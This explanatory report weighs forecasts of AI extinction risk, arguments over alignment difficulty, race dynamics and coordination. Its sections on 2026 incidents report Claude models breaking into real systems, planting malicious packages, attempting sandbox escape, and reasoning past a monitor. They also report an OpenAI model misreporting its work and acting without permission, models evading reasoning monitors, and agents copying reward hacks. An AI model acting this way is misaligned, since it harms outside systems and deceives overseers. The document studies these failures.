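Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, combines its users' predictions into a single community forecast. Around the time of the tournament, the community put the chance of an AI failure killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 3.99%, and the chance of extinction from AI at 1.9%. Both figures lie between the estimates of the two tournament groups. According to a summary of Alexander's *Through a glass darkly* (2023), the site's forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive had shown some predictive power, but were volatile and may have overreacted to individual news events.

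AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute announced this result for its own benchmark in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That summer, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, and the professionals' lead was too small to be statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that ForecastBench's resolved questions favour short-run subjects with plenty of data. The company has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but its objection applies fully to extinction, a long-run subject with little data.

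Two AI forecasters put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI with cryptographic checks on data centres at 1% and 2.2%. The AI safety movement was spending heavily on this goal. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander admits to dismissing the estimates as outside what such systems are good at, and to finding this awkward in an essay about how people would ignore AI forecasters. The doubt is fair, but people are likely to remember it mainly when they dislike the forecast.

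In September the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing risk forecasts from four leading AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the models' median forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The table lists it with the other forecasts of roughly the same event.

| Forecasters | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% |
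| Metaculus community, around the same time | 3.99% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 5% |
| Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | 12% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | 12.3% |

The AI models and the superforecasters are at opposite ends of the table. Their answers should be close together if short-run accuracy were a reliable guide to this question, although the four years of AI progress between them may explain part of the gap. The models' answers also vary. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

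## What tests and incidents say about alignment failure

Developers can test whether today's AI systems do what people want, although nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100. In 2026 they reported a series of failures, which are most relevant to the probability of alignment failure. Estimates of how hard alignment is already varied widely. Carlsmith's reviewers, for example, gave his premise about it probabilities as different as 0.1% and 90%. New evidence can be informative without bringing such estimates close together.

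### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect failure

Engineers make an AI system by running a training program that adjusts billions of numbers in small steps until the system's outputs score well, and nobody knows what most of the numbers do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this produces good scores without determining the system's goals. An AI that wants to help people and an AI that only wants their approval will both be helpful in training, but they will behave differently once deceiving people becomes an easier way to win approval than helping them.

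Their main comparison is with evolution, which Soares also discussed on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it gave people a taste for sex and sweet food. For most of human history those tastes led to children and calories. Then people invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners, which let them satisfy the same tastes without having children or taking in calories. A superintelligence could invent far more options than we can, so a small difference between its goals and ours might have enormous effects.

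Their other main argument is that the first critical attempt has to succeed. While an AI is too weak to take over, its developers can find a fault, correct it and retrain the system. Once the AI is strong enough to take over, a serious fault may leave nobody able to correct it. The developers' methods therefore have to work the first time on a system more capable than any they have tested. Good test results would not be reassuring if the system were hiding its goals until it was capable enough to act on them, which Grey and Segerie call a "treacherous turn".

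Yudkowsky and Soares are warning about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", as the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped puts it. Someone could agree with them and still hope that better techniques will be developed in time.

A common objection is that computers don't want anything. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) grants that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI can act as if it wants things whether or not it has inner desires. A chess program feels no wish to win, but you can predict its moves well by assuming it wants to keep its queen. This answer seems good enough for AI systems that pursue a task over many steps. It doesn't tell us which goals they will have, so that part of the case still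 depends on the argument about training.

### Why optimists expect training to work

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope take the opposite view in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*. They point out that developers can read and change every number inside an AI system, while parents and governments can only influence a person from outside. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how to change each number to improve the system's score. They argue that if a system were using some of its circuitry for a secret murder plot, training would gradually repurpose that circuitry to improve the score.

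Belrose and Pope also compare training with the brain's reward system, which gives most people similar basic values, such as concern for their friends and family, even though its signals are crude. Developers control their training signals much more precisely. Because human writing is full of moral judgements, they expect an AI to learn human values early, before it is capable enough to deceive anyone.

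Other optimists rely more on people noticing faults and correcting them. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, treats AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way physics and biology are but perhaps more so, and wants its risks managed in similar ways. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety, which he treats as ordinary engineering, from AI doom.

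Belrose and Pope's argument about circuitry works well against a plot that lowers the system's score, but less well against a hidden goal that barely lowers it during training. An AI that behaves well only because good behaviour is useful to it for now gets the same score as one that cares about people, so training does little to replace one with the other. But the comparison with evolution also has a weakness, because evolution could not adapt humans to contraception before it existed, while developers can look for situations in which a system misbehaves and add them to its training. Much therefore depends on whether developers find the dangerous situations before a mistake becomes irreversible.

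### A newcomer in the middle

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, used to dismiss the risk of extinction from AI. In a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released, he argued mainly that AI would need desires before it could want to kill us. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now calls this a "layer-1" argument, meaning one of the first to come to mind, which already has well-known replies.

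Gowers began to reconsider after joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He has since learned disturbing details of the Hugging Face break-in, and he read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day and found it better than he had expected. He still calls himself "far too uncertain" to persuade anybody of a particular position. He thinks this uncertainty is a reason to work on the problem, since cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

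Gowers had used the objection about wants himself and had no professional stake in giving it up, so his doing so is mild evidence that the objection does badly under scrutiny. It is not evidence for a high probability of alignment failure. Losing a bad argument for safety should make a person less confident that we are safe, but how much less depends on the other arguments.

### Claude models in outside systems

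On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had also entered outside companies' systems. It reported three incidents that month and a fourth in September, when it published a detailed assessment of what had gone wrong.

All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret piece of text. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it. One leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a real security company's database.

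*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave Anthropic's initial explanation, that the models had simply mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in its September assessment. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. To test this, researchers returned to points in the record of the incident, edited the evidence the model saw and ran it again. When the internet looked more real, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it continue.

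The company also built simulated versions of the exercises and ran several models through them. The table shows how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, and how often it tried to escape its test environment in other coding tasks.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
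| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that its newest models do much better than Mythos 5, but on severely harmful actions they do no better than Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the table. The fall in escape attempts is more encouraging. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order of the models, because the results depend on how its automated tester works. It also thinks the rates are probably too high, because the tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only when they said their surroundings were fake, which was true in these tests.

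An optimist can point to the likely remedy, which is training models to accept failure when a task is impossible. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic made a version that included such exercises but released one without them, partly because employees found it more usable. The company now calls that decision a mistake. When researchers later went back to a point midway through training and added a wider range of these exercises, the average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

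A pessimist can point out that Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its monitors, which reads records of a model's work afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

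The incidents are not examples of the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence. The incidents were also uncommon. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as severe, although most of those records can't have involved a similar opportunity. But the absence of scheming in these models is weak evidence of how systems would behave if they were capable enough to recognise a test and behave well until it ended. Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably fix the faults it found, but that making extremely powerful models reliably aligned is still unsolved.

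The UK AI Security Institute separately recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its tests of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model hadn't met the company's standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when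 this might be unsafe.

The case shows that a more capable model can be less well aligned than the one before it, and that testers can catch the problem before release. It can't show how often testers miss such problems, and a much more capable system might deceive them in ways they couldn't detect.

The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, illustrates a related difficulty. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, but that its written reasoning has become harder to monitor. It has more control over what appears there and can sometimes evade monitors in tests designed to make it try. Fewer observed violations are less reassuring if monitoring has got worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors catch 90% of an older model's violations and record 10 in every thousand tasks. They catch only 40% of a newer model's violations and record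 five. The true rates are

$$\frac{10}{0.9} \approx 11 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{5}{0.4} \approx 12.5$$

per thousand, so the newer model is slightly worse although its record looks twice as good.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most tests examine one AI system at a time, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies AI agents that can see one another's work. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the rules forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

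When working alone, 7% of agents using one OpenAI model cheated. When they could see in the shared record that a teammate had cheated and that the checker had accepted the work, 94% cheated. Rejecting cheats only partly discouraged copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw the cheats still copied them.

Agents may copy the cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because it is the only example they have of code that passes. Both reasons seem to matter. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission accounts for some of the copying, but most agents still cheated without it.

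The results differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If it cheated more than 3.5% of the time, there would be less than a 5% chance of getting 84 honest answers in a row, so cheating is at least rare for this model in this setting. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and mentions another study in which an earlier Anthropic model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

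The cheating also didn't always last. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents tested on a second problem cheated.

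These experiments can't show whether a far more capable system would have dangerous goals of its own. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Copying a teammate's trick is also very different from planning a takeover. The lesson about testing is more likely to apply to such systems, since a developer who tested the OpenAI model alone would have seen a cheating rate of 7% and might have missed the 94% rate.

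### How far the evidence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. It is simplest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If $H$ is the claim that alignment is hard and $E$ is the new evidence, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

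The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the evidence is if alignment is hard than if it isn't.

Two people can interpret an incident in the same way and still end up with probabilities that are further apart. Suppose an optimist gives a 5% chance that alignment is hard, a pessimist gives 50%, and both think some incident is three times as likely if alignment is hard as if it isn't. The optimist's odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%, and the pessimist's rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which is 75%. The gap between them grows from 45 percentage points to 61. The table continues the example with more evidence of the same strength.

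| Independent pieces of evidence | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 45 |
| 1 | 14% | 75% | 61 |
| 2 | 32% | 90% | 58 |
| 3 | 59% | 96% | 38 |

Three such observations, if independent, would convince the optimist that alignment is probably hard. Anthropic's four incidents in 2026 weren't independent, because the same outside partner built the exercises in all four and the models came from one company. Treating them as independent would multiply the odds that alignment is hard by 81, when a factor of three might be more accurate.

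If both camps thought an incident equally likely, it should not change either camp's estimate. Suppose an incident has a 90% chance of happening whether alignment is hard or easy. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the optimist's 5% and the pessimist's 50% stay the same, however shocking the incident is. Belrose and Pope never claimed that AI systems would be free of faults, and Yudkowsky and Soares expected many. An optimist who thought reckless behaviour was normal for a new technology therefore need not become more pessimistic after reading about Mythos 5, but one who had been confident that training had already removed such behaviour should become much more pessimistic.

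People may also disagree about the likelihood ratio, depending on which facts about Mythos 5 they emphasise. Anthropic's checks missed the problem, which favours the pessimists, but researchers soon found a training change that seemed to help, which favours the optimists. A ratio between 1 and 2 seems reasonable for the 2026 evidence as a whole. At most, that would raise a 5% estimate to about 10% and a 50% estimate to 67%. Someone who moved from 5% to 50% because of these incidents alone would be treating them as 19 times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is not, which is difficult to justify when all the known failures were attempts to complete an assigned task.

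### Observations that would separate the camps

Both camps expect developers to reduce the faults they already know about, so progress on those is weak evidence for either side. Tests that nobody has trained for are more useful, because optimists expect good behaviour to carry over to them, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect systems to keep failing in new ways. Anthropic's results on biased reasoning give the optimists some support. The company hadn't been tracking the problem closely, yet average scores fell from between 4.5 and 6 in most older models to below 2 in the newest. The improvement wasn't steady, as Mythos 5 averaged about 4.

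Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. If training works as Belrose and Pope describe, such differences between observed and unobserved behavior should shrink as developers improve training. If systems are instead learning to satisfy their overseers, the differences should persist or become harder to find.

Researchers could also train a system to have a hidden goal and ask a second team to find and remove it without telling them what it is. If teams kept succeeding as systems became more capable, that would support the claim that people can find and correct faults, while repeated failures would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

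The clearest evidence for the pessimists would be a system that pursued aims beyond its task, for instance by secretly gathering money or computing power for later use. Evidence for the optimists is harder to get, because a capable system with bad goals might hide them. A pessimist might think that a system would pass a thorough test 90% of the time if alignment is hard and 95% of the time if it is easy. A failure is then twice as likely if alignment is hard, and would raise a 50% estimate that alignment is hard to 67%. A pass would lower that estimate only to about 49%, so it would take about 13 independent passes to cancel out one failure. The pessimist can fairly give the two results such different weight, provided that passes do count for something.

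## What companies and governments do, and the odds of coordination failure

Few people have published a probability that companies and governments will fail to cooperate on AI. Surveys seldom include the question, and many forecasters avoid it by assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. Carlsmith's argument has no separate premise for such a failure either.

Coordination is hard to forecast partly because it comes in degrees. A hotline for reporting accidents and a treaty that limits the size of training runs are both forms of coordination, but the hotline is much more likely. A forecast can also influence the outcome, since people who read that a treaty has a 2% chance may stop working for one.

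### The race as a game

Suppose two companies each decide whether to pace their work or race. Company A's payoff, in invented numbers, is 3 if both pace, 4 if only A races, 1 if only its rival races, and 2 if both race. If either company races, there is also some risk of a catastrophe that reduces both payoffs to zero. The table shows A's expected payoff at two levels of risk.

| Company A | Rival | A's payoff at 10% risk | A's payoff at 40% risk |
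|---|---|---|---|
| Paces | Paces | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Paces | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Paces | Races | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Races | Races | 1.8 | 1.2 |

At 10%, A does better by racing whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both race and get 1.8 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. At 40%, A still prefers to race against a racing rival, but it prefers to pace if the rival paces, so a joint slowdown can last as long as each trusts the other. If $p$ is the risk, the change comes where

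$$4(1-p) = 3$$

which is at 25%. Pessimism about alignment can therefore be a reason for optimism about coordination, but only if both companies are pessimistic. If A puts the risk at 40% and its rival puts it at 10%, the rival will race anyway and A will race too.

According to *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that well-meaning developers face a prisoner's dilemma if responsible development costs anything extra. An example in the paper suggests that whether they face this dilemma also depends on how dangerous they think racing is.

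Researchers have had people and language models play similar games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one in which a race lasts nine rounds on average. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5, and the unsafe choice always brings a larger reward in that round. But each unsafe choice makes the company more likely to lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with human players in which their position in the race and their rivals' earlier moves influenced how often they took risks. Players who were behind had a reason to take risks even if they didn't enjoy risk, because an unsafe move gave them a chance to catch up. These findings are tentative because they come from exploratory analyses. In the game, a company's unsafe choices also put only that company at risk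 of losing everything. A real AI catastrophe would harm careful companies too, which weakens the incentive to be careful.

### How rivals and information affect safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which $n$ teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

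A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity. If $e$ is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in a rival's place is worth $es$. The team has a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, so the cut also costs it $\varepsilon/n$ in extra disaster risk. The gain and the cost balance when

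$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both make teams less careful.

If every team knows every other team's capability, safety depends on the size of the lead. Say the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$, which is then also the chance that its AI works. If it accepts second place, it gets $(1-e)s$. It will accept second place only if

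$$s-\Delta \le (1-e)s, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

With full enmity and a lead of 0.1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

The next table applies the model's formulas with $\mu = 1$. At this value, the most capable team possible leads the least capable by as much as a team gains from dropping all its precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
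|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages show what raises or lowers the risk, but they are not forecasts of real disasters. Adding rivals raises the risk in every column, although Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

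In the model, information surprisingly makes the race more dangerous. AI companies today are closest to the last column, because they publish test scores and can see how narrow the gaps are. Rivals may have concluded from METR's November report on how fast Anthropic was improving that they needed to hurry. But this result concerns information about capability, while a company that wants to honour an agreement needs to know what precautions its rivals are taking. The model leaves out such agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements depend on.

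Role-playing exercises give some support to the model's emphasis on rivalry. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. Since the players and organisers decided what was plausible, the finding mainly shows what informed people expect.

### The few explicit estimates

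Eli Lifland once split up his overall estimate in a way that shows how much of his hope depended on coordination. At the time, he still gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving before 2025. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50% and divided the remaining 50% into three parts:

- 10% in which alignment turns out not to be very hard
- 20% in which people solve it mostly through hard technical work, without much help from governance
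- 20% in which technical work succeeds with strong help from governance, which gives researchers time to study AI systems that are useful but not yet too dangerous

If strong governance became impossible, his estimate of catastrophe would rise to at most 70%, and to less than that if technical work alone could prevent catastrophe in some futures in the last group. The 20% counts only the futures in which coordination happens and people also solve alignment, so his probability of coordination must have been at least 20% and could have been much higher.

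Lifland was unsure whether coordination would be easier if AGI came later. A longer wait would probably bring more warning shots, but the leading companies by then might care less about alignment. He put the risk at 60% if AGI came between 2025 and 2030 and at 45% if it came after 2060.

Kokotajlo's figures separate the chance of a deal (5–20%) from the risk with one (roughly 15%) and without one (more likely than not). If "more likely than not" means 60%, and both figures refer to the same event, a 20% chance of a deal gives a total risk of

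$$0.20 \times 0.15 + 0.80 \times 0.60 = 0.51$$

or 51%. With a 5% chance of a deal, the total is 58%. On these numbers a deal would cut the risk by three-quarters, but it is unlikely enough to have only a small effect on the total.

The two AI forecasters gave lower probabilities for a US–China treaty, 1% and 2.2%, but they may have been forecasting a narrower event. Their treaty had to include cryptographic checks, while a deal like Kokotajlo's could use other kinds. None of these figures covers a more modest agreement among American companies alone, which would be easier to reach.

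### What companies and governments did in 2026

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was his fear that within 6–12 months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face break-in could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

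Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that some of the most useful agreements between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

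Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected it, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Zuckerberg argued that each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, partly because it could be liable for harm. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that Anthropic wanted a slowdown to protect itself from lawsuits. A selfish motive would help coordination, because a company that slows down to protect itself is less likely to cheat. But liability can't deter a company from risking human extinction, because nobody would be alive to sue it.

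Trump dismissed the warnings the next day. He accepted that the country could have guardrails but said "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Given the legal obstacles, this was a setback for agreements between American companies as well as for diplomacy.

#### Agreements and statements

The September endorsements of a slowdown are weak evidence that rivals will agree to one, because an executive who expected no agreement could endorse a slowdown without giving anything up. Coordination requires at least two rivals to accept a limit or a check, or to share safety work.

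The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, meets this definition in a weak form. The one-page document provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" but that it creates no legally binding rules. It also does nothing to slow the race. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting companies police themselves.

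After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Sharing this information is a form of coordination that might help in a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let in embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with them. The companies made these promises separately rather than by agreement. The promises could still matter more than the accord, because companies can't enforce a limit on one another without a way to check who is keeping to it.

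#### Delays that one company chose alone

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra and the measures Anthropic announced on 30 November were real sacrifices, but no rival gave up anything in return for either. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

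Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. With the proposed law, they would add up to

$$6 \times 60 = 360 \quad \text{to} \quad 6 \times 90 = 540$$

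days, or about 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two Amodei wanted. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Even so, most of the benefit depends on a law that does not exist.

In mid-September, Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reported that no leading company was willing to risk slowing down alone. Anthropic's six-week delay shows this was slightly too pessimistic. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. Investors may have thought caution was good for business, or that the delay was too short to matter.

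Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He might count a modest slowdown as success, but Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop, would not, so a forecaster has to say whether it counts.

### Whether public support is enough

Optimists can point to public opinion. Hendrix collects five American polls from 2026:

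| Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should stop or slow down until their AI's safety can be evaluated | 77% | not published | not published |
| Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News, January | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
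| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |

Quinnipiac and CBS asked about a week apart whether companies should slow down or stop, but their results differ by 22 percentage points. Quinnipiac's wording probably explains much of the gap, since it included a reason for slowing down and a point at which development could resume. Republicans' answers also suggest that some people who think AI is moving too fast don't want companies to slow down or stop. Most Republicans said it was moving too fast in all three polls that covered this question and published results by party, but only 41% told CBS that companies should slow down or stop.

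Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks the November midterm elections showed how strongly voters feel and gave politicians room to discuss a pause. Polls partly support him. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be a government priority, with little difference between the parties. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so it's unclear which politicians would gain from acting. Voters who want slower AI may also choose candidates based on other issues.

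### Whether anyone could enforce a slowdown

Hendrycks now wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as those that predict protein structures. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and use the pause to make them safer. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

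The supply of chips is the best reason to think Hodak is wrong, at least for now. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and the largest training runs need enormous numbers of them in data centres that are hard to hide. Inspectors could monitor these sites without monitoring everyone's computer.

This gets harder as software improves. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, then after three years a fixed limit would allow AI that would once have needed

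$$6^3 = 216$$

times as much computing power as the limit permits. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller sites, or restrict research on algorithms, and Hodak's objection would become stronger. A limit on training also can't control models that already exist. Players stole models or algorithmic secrets so often in the simulation games that *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* lists this among the most common events. China also encourages companies to release models that anybody can download and modify, and no government can recall those.

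China may not want to take part in a slowdown. It has called the American campaign for one a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei wants stricter controls on chip exports to China so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. Those controls might make a slowdown more acceptable in Washington, but they give China a reason to see it as a way to keep China behind.

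#### The record of arms control

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, though bitter rivals, signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors confirm it. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites one expert who thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties. Missiles are easier to count than software improvements, and governments controlled the missiles directly, while private companies build most advanced AI.

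Speed may be the bigger problem. Talks on the missile treaty began in 1981 and took six years, whereas Amodei fears disastrous AI attacks within 6–12 months. Governments can act faster after a scare. Within ten months of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a hotline and had joined Britain in signing a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. But they had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so much of the preparation was already done. If AI agreements follow the same pattern, what governments can agree after a serious accident will depend largely on the work they did on inspections and limits before it.

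## Studies of why informed people disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. This was a longer and better conversation than the tournament had allowed, so it should have narrowed the gap if the two sides still disagreed because they had spent too little time on each other's arguments.

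### Eight weeks of discussion

The 22 participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, were split evenly between sceptics and people worried about AI. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven worried participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

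For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A takeover that left most people alive would not count.

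| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The worried group's median estimate began 250 times as high as the sceptics' and ended about 170 times as high. Little of this small change came from argument. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

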